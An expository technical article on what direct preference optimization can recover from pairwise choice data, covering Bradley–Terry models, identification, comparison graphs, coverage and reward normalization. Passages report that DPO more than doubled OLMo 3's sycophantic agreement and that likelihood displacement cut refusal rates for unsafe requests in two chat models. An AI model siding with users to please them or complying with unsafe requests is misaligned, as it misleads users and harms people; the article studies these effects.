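# What direct preference optimization can and cannot recover from pairwise choices

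## How pairwise choices become an implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two responses someone preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Researchers call a model in this role a policy. DPO adjusts the policy directly, and in doing so also fits an implicit reward function, which gives each response a score but is never written down.

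The model of choice that DPO uses is much older than language models. Psychologists and economists used it to study how people choose an occupation or a way of getting to work, and they worked out which features of a person's preferences such choices can determine. Their results apply to DPO because it uses the same formula.

### What the data look like

A single record holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose the prompt asks how to remove a red wine stain from a cotton shirt. One response gives four short steps, and the other gives the same steps after two paragraphs about tannins. An annotator picks the short one. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice or how strongly the annotator felt, and it often doesn't identify the annotator.

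Developers want pairwise choices because a model trained only to predict text is hard to steer, even though it has absorbed a lot of information. Training it on example answers helps, but Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one. A comparison also includes a response to avoid.

In 2026, DPO was a routine training stage for openly documented models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in a Swiss model family, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) in a Japanese one, and *Jais 2* (2026) in an Arabic-centred one, with over 200,000 pairs. Apertus 1.5 and the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) were trained with an online version, in which the model being trained generates new responses and a second model scores them.

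A machine often makes the choices. For their fixed dataset, Xu and colleagues generated responses with 24 models and had a large Qwen model rate each one from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. They averaged the four ratings and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which gave 245,898 pairs. DPO's mathematics is the same whether a person or a program chooses, but a reward fitted to these pairs summarizes the Qwen model's ratings, so it can describe people's preferences only as well as those ratings do.

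### Why a choice has a probability

An annotator who sees the same pair twice may choose differently the second time, and two annotators may disagree. A model of choice therefore has to produce probabilities. In a random utility model, each option j has a utility

U_j = u_j + ε_j

where u_j is fixed and ε_j is random, and the person picks the option with the highest total.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 to study perception. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field for economists, McFadden (1976) gives two interpretations of the random term. Each person may draw new noise at every choice, or each person may have fixed tastes that differ from other people's, with the experimenter picking a person at random and offering one choice. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so if each annotator answers only once, no number of choices can show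 whether individual annotators are inconsistent or simply differ from one another.

A person picks a over b when ε_b − ε_a is smaller than u_a − u_b. The probability of this depends only on the difference in utility and the distribution of the noise. Thurstone assumed normal noise. The logit formula comes from Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on the right. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Ransom works through the integral in *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a lecture for economics students.

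1. Hold ε_a fixed. Option a wins if ε_b falls below ε_a + u_a − u_b, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(ε_a + u_a − u_b))).
2. Average over ε_a, whose density is exp(−ε_a) · exp(−exp(−ε_a)). The two double exponentials combine into exp(−exp(−ε_a) · [1 + exp(u_b − u_a)]).
3. Substitute t = exp(−ε_a). What remains is the integral of exp(−t · [1 + exp(u_b − u_a)]) for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(u_b − u_a)).

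Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u_a) gives

P(a over b) = exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + exp(u_b)).

With more than two options, the denominator has one such term for each.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without any noise. He started from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Writing each weight as exp(u_j) gives the logit formula. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published in 1974, made the formula a practical tool for economists. As McFadden later recounted, noise that is independent and identically distributed across options yields Luce's formula if and only if it is Gumbel.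 (The survey uses the name "Weibull", which now belongs to a different distribution.)

For two options, the logit formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ is the link function, which turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal the reward gap. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1.10 means a is chosen 75% of the time, and a gap of 2.20 means 90%. These rewards are utilities divided by the noise scale, so a large gap can mean a strong preference or little noise in the choices.

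### From choices to a trained policy

Before DPO, developers usually trained a model on pairwise choices in two stages. They first fitted an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores each response, by setting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. They then used reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the penalized objective but doesn't use a separate reward network.

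The objective, for a prompt x, is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a response drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The developer sets β, the weight on the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, including one that scores highly only because of an error in the reward.

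This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is optimal, take logs and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*.

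The solution is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible text to calculate Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues saw that the choice data make the sum unnecessary. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β log(π*(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π*(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)).

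The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. A developer can calculate it for any response from the probabilities that the two policies assign to its text. What remains is to fit the policy to the choices by maximum likelihood. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

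Training starts from the reference policy, where both log ratios are zero and the predicted probability of every choice is one half. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The worse the current implicit reward predicts a choice, the larger the update, so pairs that it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Annotators choose a over b 75% of the time, a over c 75% of the time, and split evenly between b and c. Rewards of 1.10 for a and zero for the others fit these choices. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of a by three and rescales, giving probabilities of 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29 (rounded). The implicit rewards are then 0.76 for a and −0.34 for b and c. All three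 are lower than the original rewards by log Z, so the gap is still 1.10. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy's probability for a is 0.69, and the gap is again 1.10. The choices are the same in both cases, so the two policies differ only because the developer set β differently.

Writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function differs by such an amount from one of the form β log(π / π_ref), provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. A sufficiently flexible policy can therefore represent any choice probabilities that an explicit Bradley–Terry reward can.

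In practice, developers alter the loss. When Xu and colleagues trained the larger Apertus model on their fixed dataset, they used a length-normalized version, which divides each log ratio by the number of tokens (word pieces) in the response. This version fits a per-token average score to the choices, and the trained policy is no longer the exact solution of the penalized objective for that score.

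The loss can also be minimized on pairs that nobody judged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines one such case, the open model OLMo 3. For 125,000 of its training pairs, the developers took the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Let p_L and p_S be the probabilities that the large and the small model assign to a response. Given two responses a and b, the odds that a came from the large model and b from the small one, instead of the reverse, are p_L(a) · p_S(b) to p_L(b) · p_S(a). This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(p_L / p_S). Even with a perfect fit, the reward measures only how much more likely the large model is than the small one to produce a response.

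This affects behaviour. The rate at which the 7B version of OLMo 3 sided with users to please them, known as sycophantic agreement, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on the large-against-small pairs produced a higher rate than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

### What it means for data to identify a preference

A training run always returns a policy, and with it an implicit reward, but the data may not single out that reward. Econometricians treat this as a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, the probabilities of the observable data determine it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) suggests starting from what unlimited data of the available type would reveal, then checking whether only one value of the quantity is compatible with it.

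Unlimited data would determine the probability of each choice for every pair that annotators see. McFadden calls such probabilities observable because the observed frequencies approach them as the choice is repeated.

More data reduces the error in the estimated reward gap but cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. If 75 of 100 annotators choose a over b, the estimated gap is 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.23. With 10,000 annotators and the same split, the standard error is about 0.023. But rewards of 1.10 for a and 0 for b predict the same 75% share for a as rewards of 101.10 and 100, so further choices cannot distinguish between these two sets of rewards.

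Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two accounts observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. On their definition, a function of the unknowns is identifiable if it takes the same value in all equivalent accounts. Part of a model can therefore be identified even when the whole is not. The two sets of rewards above have different levels but the same gap, so under Bradley–Terry the gap is identified and the levels are not.

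Pairwise choices also cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel. Their probabilities depend on the noise only through the distribution of ε_b − ε_a, which is logistic for Gumbel noise. A symmetric noise distribution, quite unlike the Gumbel, also has logistic differences, so a person with either kind of noise would make each pairwise choice with the same probability. The probabilities would differ only for choices among three or more options, which DPO data never record.

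When data fail to identify a quantity, researchers can collect a different kind of data or add an assumption. Lewbel stresses that some assumptions are always present, even in experiments. DPO assumes, among other things, a logistic link and a single reward function for all annotators. If an assumption is wrong, training still converges, but the result may be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

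Machine-learning researchers have had less cause to worry about this than economists. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that they have usually controlled the process that generates their data, typically a simulator, and could produce more on demand. When they have only a fixed file of past choices, they are in the same position as economists.

### What one might want to recover

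Whether preference data are sufficient depends on what the developer wants from them. The possible targets, roughly from the least to the most demanding, are:

- Choice probabilities for the pairs that annotators compared. These need no theory of preference if many annotators see each pair. When each pair appears only once, as is common, even these estimates rely on a model to pool information across pairs.
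- A ranking of the responses to a prompt. The majority choices have to be consistent, so that if a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. The exact shape of the link does not matter, as long as a higher reward means a better than even chance of winning.
- Reward gaps in noise units. Here the shape of the link does matter. With a logistic link, a response that wins 99% of the time has a reward gap 4.2 times as large as one that wins 75% of the time. With Thurstone's normal noise, the ratio is 3.4.
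- The KL-optimal policy, meaning the exact solution π* for a given β and reference policy. This requires reward gaps among all the responses that the reference policy might generate, including those that no annotator saw.
- Average utility, the mean across annotators of the utility each assigns to a response. This requires a unit that is comparable between people. A 75% share for a might come from annotators who all mildly prefer it, or from a slightly pleased majority and a minority who find it offensive. Average utility could favour a in one case and b in the other.
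- The distribution of preferences across people. McFadden shows with three options that pairwise probabilities set limits on the share of people who hold each ranking, without fixing it. Suppose every pair among a, b and c splits evenly. Half the annotators may rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, in which case b is nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings may be equally common, and b is the favourite of one annotator in three.

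## Choosing which responses to compare

The developer of a preference dataset chooses which responses to compare, and annotators then choose between them. Adding annotators cannot make up for what the developer leaves out of the comparisons.

### What the data fix without a model

Hold the prompt fixed, and let f(a, b) be the share of records in which annotators chose a and rejected b. Two quantities follow without any theory of preference:

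m(a, b) = f(a, b) + f(b, a)

ω(a, b) = f(a, b) / m(a, b).

Comparison data for two responses, a and b, can be described by how often the pair appears and the probability that a wins when it does. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call the full set of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution, which is undefined for pairs that never appear.

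A Bradley–Terry model can represent these probabilities if and only if each response has a positive weight h such that f(a, b) / f(b, a) = h(a) / h(b) for every compared pair. The reward is then log h. If there are three responses and every pair is compared, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.

The condition always holds, with reward log(p₊ / p₋), if the developer draws the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the rejected response from another, p₋. The large-against-small pairs used for OLMo 3 have this structure. The condition can also hold without independence. When an annotator picks between two responses drawn from the same policy, the chosen and rejected responses depend on each other, but the condition still holds if the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

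Pukdee and colleagues warn that creating chosen responses by editing the rejected ones badly violates independence. If the edited version always counts as the winner, its odds of winning are infinite, which no finite reward gap can reproduce.

### What fitting does to these probabilities

Let q(a, b) be the fitted model's probability that a beats b. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss is the sum of −f(a, b) · log q(a, b) over all ordered pairs. Pukdee and colleagues rewrite it as follows.

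1. Group the two orders of each pair. Together they contribute m · [−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q)].
2. The bracket is a cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of ω plus the KL divergence from ω to q, treating each as the probability of a yes-or-no event.
3. The entropy does not depend on the model. Minimizing the loss therefore means minimizing the sum of m · KL(ω ‖ q) over the compared pairs.

If a Bradley–Terry model can represent the choices, the minimum is zero and the fitted probabilities are correct for every compared pair. Otherwise, the result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

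Suppose annotators choose a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time, but split evenly between a and c. No set of rewards fits all three rates. If the three pairs are equally common, the fitted probabilities are 58% for a over b, 58% for b over c and 67% for a over c. If the first two pairs are each ten times as common as the third, the fitted probabilities become 71%, 71% and 86%, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. How often the developer samples each pair affects the fit in a similar way when the misfit comes from disagreement between annotators.

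Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with a known target reward. They made a second version of the data by shifting some choice probabilities in cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a), so that the data no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model but the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. As the number of records grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the altered data. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered data. A reward estimate that stabilizes as data accumulate is therefore not evidence that the model fits.

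### The comparison graph

If each response to a prompt has its own separate reward, the data identify the reward gap between two responses only when a chain of comparisons connects them. When annotators compare a with b and b with c, the gap between a and c is the sum of the two measured gaps, even though nobody compared a with c. If the only other comparison is between d and e, adding 5 to the rewards of both d and e changes no predicted choice, so the gap between a and d could be anything.

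Estimating a gap through a chain of comparisons relies on the assumption that log-odds add up along the chain. Sampling error also accumulates. If each link has 100 comparisons and one response is chosen in 75% of them, the standard error of the estimated log-odds gap is 0.23 for one link, 0.33 for two and 0.73 for ten.

Pukdee and colleagues define a connectivity degree, λ, which measures how well the comparisons link the responses. For any two candidate reward functions, they calculate the average squared difference between the reward gaps the two functions predict for the pairs that annotators saw. They divide this by the variance of the difference between the two rewards across the responses that matter to the developer. λ is the lowest value this ratio can take for any two candidates. When λ is near zero, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the data and still differ widely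 elsewhere.

When each response has its own reward, λ is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the comparison frequencies. For three equally important responses, λ is 3 if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, 1.5 if they split comparisons evenly between two pairs, and 0 if they compare only one pair.

### Margin, connectivity and sample size

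A fitted reward ranks two responses correctly if the error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so large gaps (or margins) tolerate more error. Pukdee and colleagues combine this with connectivity. With high probability, and for any threshold k, the share of pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly is at least

Pr(true gap ≥ k) − D · C / (k² · λ).

D is a constant, and C falls as the dataset grows and rises with the flexibility of the reward model. C also grows quickly with the range of rewards the model allows, because an almost certain choice carries little information about the size of the gap between the two responses' rewards.

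The simulations used 16 items and a small neural network. Spacing the rewards evenly without changing the ranking raised accuracy, mostly in small samples. The simulations also varied how the rejected responses were drawn. Uniform draws gave a connectivity of 3.3, and slightly favoring poor responses gave 4.0. Connectivity fell to 0.03 when almost all the draws were very poor responses, and to 0.006 when almost all were very good ones. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Optimizing the draws for connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

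They also trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
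| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Despite its smaller margin, SHP beats the two datasets that emphasize safety, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF is slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF, even though it has about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also has an advantage because it is tested on its own kind of data. Four datasets are too few to show how much connectivity matters in practice.

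### One pair per prompt

In the comparison graph of most preference datasets, each prompt has two responses joined by one edge, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts these datasets with public chatbot arenas, where users had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times.

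Any information about other reward gaps must therefore come from parameters that all prompts share. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. The data then identify the gap between two responses that nobody compared, as long as the difference in their features is a linear combination of the differences in pairs that annotators did compare. If people prefer shorter answers across thousands of prompts, the fitted reward will also favour short answers to new prompts.

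Assuming that brevity is equally useful for every prompt can be a mistake, since readers may welcome it in advice about a wine stain but not in a proof. Held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs will not reveal this mistake, but comparisons on a kind of prompt underrepresented in the training data can. Collecting four or five responses to each prompt in a sample would also help, because each of those prompts would then have a graph of comparisons rather than a single pair.

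Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason why compared responses must answer the same prompt. Comparing responses across prompts could work for an explicit reward model, but it doesn't work for standard DPO, because the β log Z(x) terms cancel only when both responses share a prompt.

### An uncompared response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotators compare only a and b, and choose a 75% of the time. Set β = 1. Since a and b start out equal, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy makes a three times as likely as b. Here are two policies that do so:

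| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Policy 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Implicit reward, policy 1 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Implicit reward, policy 2 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 1.10 |

Both policies have the same reward gap of 1.10 between a and b and the same loss, as does any policy of the form (3t, t, 1 − 4t) with t between 0 and 0.25. But c is worse than a under policy 1 and much better than a under policy 2, where it becomes the most likely response although no annotator saw it. As *C2-DPO* (2025) points out, each pair has two unknown probabilities but supplies only one equation.

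The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not single out one of these policies, because each is the exact solution of the penalized objective for some reward of c, and the data contain no information about that reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result. The DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset is at least as good as the compared ones, every solution of that objective cuts the probability of each compared response to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value.

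In the example, suppose c is in fact as good as a. The usual objective gives about (0.55, 0.18, 0.27), and the restricted one gives about (0.15, 0.05, 0.80). Both fit the choices perfectly. The proof does not determine which one training will reach. In practice, that depends on the optimizer and what the network has learned from other prompts.

### Coverage

Reinforcement learning researchers had already studied this problem as coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the responses a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues applied the idea to preference training in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). They assumed that the responses in the data come from the reference policy and that the implicit reward is accurate on average for such responses.

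Global coverage means that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error in the implicit reward. Without it, this guarantee can fail. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives one of them zero probability. If the implicit reward is slightly too low for the other two, the leftover probability goes to the third, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

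Real language models give every text a nonzero probability, so the divergence is always finite. But C must be at least one over the probability of the least likely response. For long texts this number is enormous, which makes the guarantee useless.

Training with an explicit reward model and reinforcement learning needs less coverage than DPO. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, so the data only has to cover policies within that divergence. The scores of uncovered responses may still be wrong, but they stay in the same range.

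Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on fresh samples from the policy in training, which need no labels. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarizes Reddit posts, this reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. In the example above, a very small penalty would select the policy closest to the reference among all those that fit, about (0.58, 0.19, 0.22). This amounts to assuming, cautiously but without evidence about c, that c is as good as the average of a and b, weighted by how often the trained policy produces them. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) likewise restores a fuller penalty, which ties all unobserved responses to a common baseline.

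### When chosen responses become less likely

Policy 2 lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.4 to 0.3. By 2024, several groups had also seen chosen responses become less likely in real training runs, along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

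Their explanation is that a network represents each word as a vector, and the update favours words whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remaining direction may have little to do with either word, and the update can then favour a word with the opposite meaning.

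They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that the models had generated themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the data recorded which refusal was better but didn't compare refusing with complying. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Displacement is not always harmful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features. They compared only 50 of them, and the best response overall was not among those 50. DPO lowered the average probability of the preferred responses but raised the probability of the best response. When they instead gave each response its own parameter, the responses left out of the comparisons also gained probability, but regardless of their quality.

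Later work has mostly refined this account. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several groups that attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses, though they measure similarity differently. It also notes that displacement is a particular danger in mathematics, where few responses are correct. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows probability moving from both compared responses to outputs the model was already confident in. A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with such a term largely avoided the decline, although there was no run without it for comparison. The term is designed to keep probability on the chosen response, so it too substitutes an assumption for a missing comparison.

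Online DPO addresses the cause by drawing new pairs from the current policy, so a response that gains probability soon appears in the data. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), offline DPO needs an extra factor of 1/ε² in data to reach an error of ε, while online DPO needs only a factor of ln(1/ε) in rounds of training. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. Both methods still need a starting policy that occasionally produces good responses.

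### Checks before training

Several of these problems are visible in a dataset before anyone trains on it.

- **Count the comparisons.** For each prompt, list the responses, the pairs and the number of judgements per pair. This shows which choice probabilities the data can estimate directly, and which gaps depend entirely on shared parameters.
- **Find out how the pairs were made.** Edited responses, or a fixed rule about which source wins, mean that the reward may describe the procedure more than anyone's preferences.
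- **Estimate connectivity.** For a linear reward on a model's features, Pukdee and colleagues reduce this to finding the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. The developer has to supply a sample of the pairs that matter in use. If connectivity is poor for linear rewards, it can be no better for a richer class that includes them.
- **Look for pairs that are too similar.** Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one. Their score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², and it takes one pass through the data. In their tests on UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores consistently produced more displacement, while the number of edits separating the two texts predicted nothing useful. For the refusal data they used a length-normalized score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values, which raised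 refusal rates. Keeping more than about 15% brought the problem back, so with data like these it may be better to collect more distinct pairs than to filter.
- **Sample from the reference policy.** Sort the samples into broad kinds, such as refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and check that annotators have compared each kind with at least one other. Where they have not, a few new comparisons are worth more than many repeats of the old ones. In the three-response example, comparing c with a would be enough. If annotators split evenly, (0.55, 0.18, 0.27) would be the only policy that fits.

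## Setting the zero point and the units of reward

Even if annotators compare every response to a prompt with every other, their choices do not determine the zero point of the reward or its unit. Economists set both by convention and call this normalization. In DPO, the zero point has no effect on the trained policy, but it limits what anyone can infer from the implicit reward. The unit also affects the policy, because noisier choices have the same effect as a larger β.

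### The zero point

Choices leave one constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. Ransom gives a parallel example from economics. If being male adds the same amount to the utility of every option, that amount cancels whenever a man compares two options. Choice data can therefore show whether men prefer one option more strongly than women do, but not whether men are happier. The prompt in preference data is like the person's sex in this example. If every answer to a medical question is excellent and every answer to a legal question is poor, choices between answers to the same question cannot reveal that difference.

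DPO picks one zero point for each prompt automatically. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward. Then exp(r̂ / β) is π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), and weighting it by π_ref gives

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) = Σ_y π(y | x) = 1.

The average of exp(r̂ / β) over the reference policy's responses is always one. As *Direct Preference Optimization* points out, this condition selects a single reward function from all those that differ only by prompt-specific constants. The zero point depends on β and the reference policy as well as on the annotators' preferences.

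A response has an implicit reward of zero when training leaves its probability unchanged, whatever its quality. The average implicit reward over the trained policy's own responses to a prompt equals β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. A positive average therefore shows only that training changed the policy.

The table shows three prompts with two responses each. The noise scale and β are both 1.

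| | Utilities | Reference probabilities | Implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5, 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Prompt 2 | 0, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.57, −1.43 |
| Prompt 3 | 0, −2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.51, −0.49 |

The better response to prompt 2 has a higher implicit reward than either response to prompt 1, although its utility is lower by five. The responses to prompts 2 and 3 have the same utilities, but the better response to prompt 3 has a higher implicit reward because the reference policy rarely produced it. A developer can safely compare responses to the same prompt, but will make these mistakes when keeping only responses above a fixed implicit reward or comparing average implicit rewards on medical and legal prompts.

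The zero point of an explicit reward model is also arbitrary for each prompt, and developers have often set the average reward for each prompt to zero. Subtracting a suitable baseline makes reinforcement learning more stable without changing the optimal policy, but DPO doesn't need one.

The choice of zero can also distort diagnostics. Developers often check a reward model for bias by estimating how strongly its scores depend on a feature such as length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that adding prompt-specific constants to the reward changes a linear estimate of this dependence but not the optimal policy. They provide a version of the estimate that these constants don't affect.

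### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons across prompts can fix the zero points relative to each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing response a to prompt x₁ over response b to prompt x₂ are

r̂(x₁, a) − r̂(x₂, b) + β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

If same-prompt choices have already determined the implicit rewards, the probability of preferring a response to one prompt over a response to another gives the offset between those two prompts. A chain of such comparisons linking all the prompts determines every prompt's offset up to one shared constant.

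In 2024, Sun and colleagues studied comparisons between responses to different prompts as a way to get more accurate labels. Two responses that a model generates for the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators frequently pick the worse one. If reward gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the noise scale, about 67% of choices favour the better response, compared with 78% if the standard deviation is twice the noise scale. Mixing prompts widens the gaps. Sun and colleagues proved that this raises the average share of correct choices if rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape and if annotators' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

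In the paper's experiments, explicit reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 responses than models trained on as many same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and much smaller when it consisted of the best and the worst. The paper also describes RPO, a direct training method from the same year that compares responses to identical and similar questions and weights the comparisons by how similar the responses are.

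The annotators in these experiments were reward models with simulated noise, so every pair of prompt and response had a score on a single scale. People may not have such a scale. Someone asked whether a tip about wine stains is a better response than a proof might choose the one that answers the more interesting question, and the fitted offset would then partly measure the appeal of the prompts. Training a policy doesn't require the offsets, but they matter to a developer who wants to know which kinds of prompt the model answers worst.

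### Noise as the unit

Suppose two responses differ in utility by Δu, and the random term in each utility is Gumbel noise multiplied by a scale s. An annotator then chooses the better response with probability σ(Δu / s). Doubling both Δu and s leaves this probability unchanged, so choices determine only the ratio Δu / s.

Ransom contrasts this with linear regression, where the spread of the errors is easy to estimate. A regression on house prices has errors in dollars, but a choice between two options comes without a unit. Logit models usually set s to 1, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 1.28. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual that follows Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice, explains that the coefficients measure effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. (Economists often use "scale" for the inverse of s, so a high scale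 in their papers can mean little noise.)

In DPO, the noise scale affects the policy as follows.

1. With unlimited data and a correct model, the gap in implicit reward equals the log-odds of the choice, Δu / s.
2. The gap in implicit reward is also β times the difference between the two responses' log ratios, log(π / π_ref). That difference is therefore Δu / (sβ).
3. A policy that maximizes expected utility minus B times the KL divergence has a difference in log ratios of Δu / B.

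Matching the last two results gives B = sβ, where B is the penalty in units of utility and s is the noise scale. The developer chooses β but doesn't know s, and so doesn't know B.

Suppose Δu = 2, β = 1 and the two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. If s = 1, annotators choose the better response 88% of the time and the trained policy is (0.88, 0.12). If s = 2, they choose it 73% of the time and the policy is (0.73, 0.27). The utilities are the same in both cases, but the policy changes less when annotators are noisier. The policy matches the choice shares here only because β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

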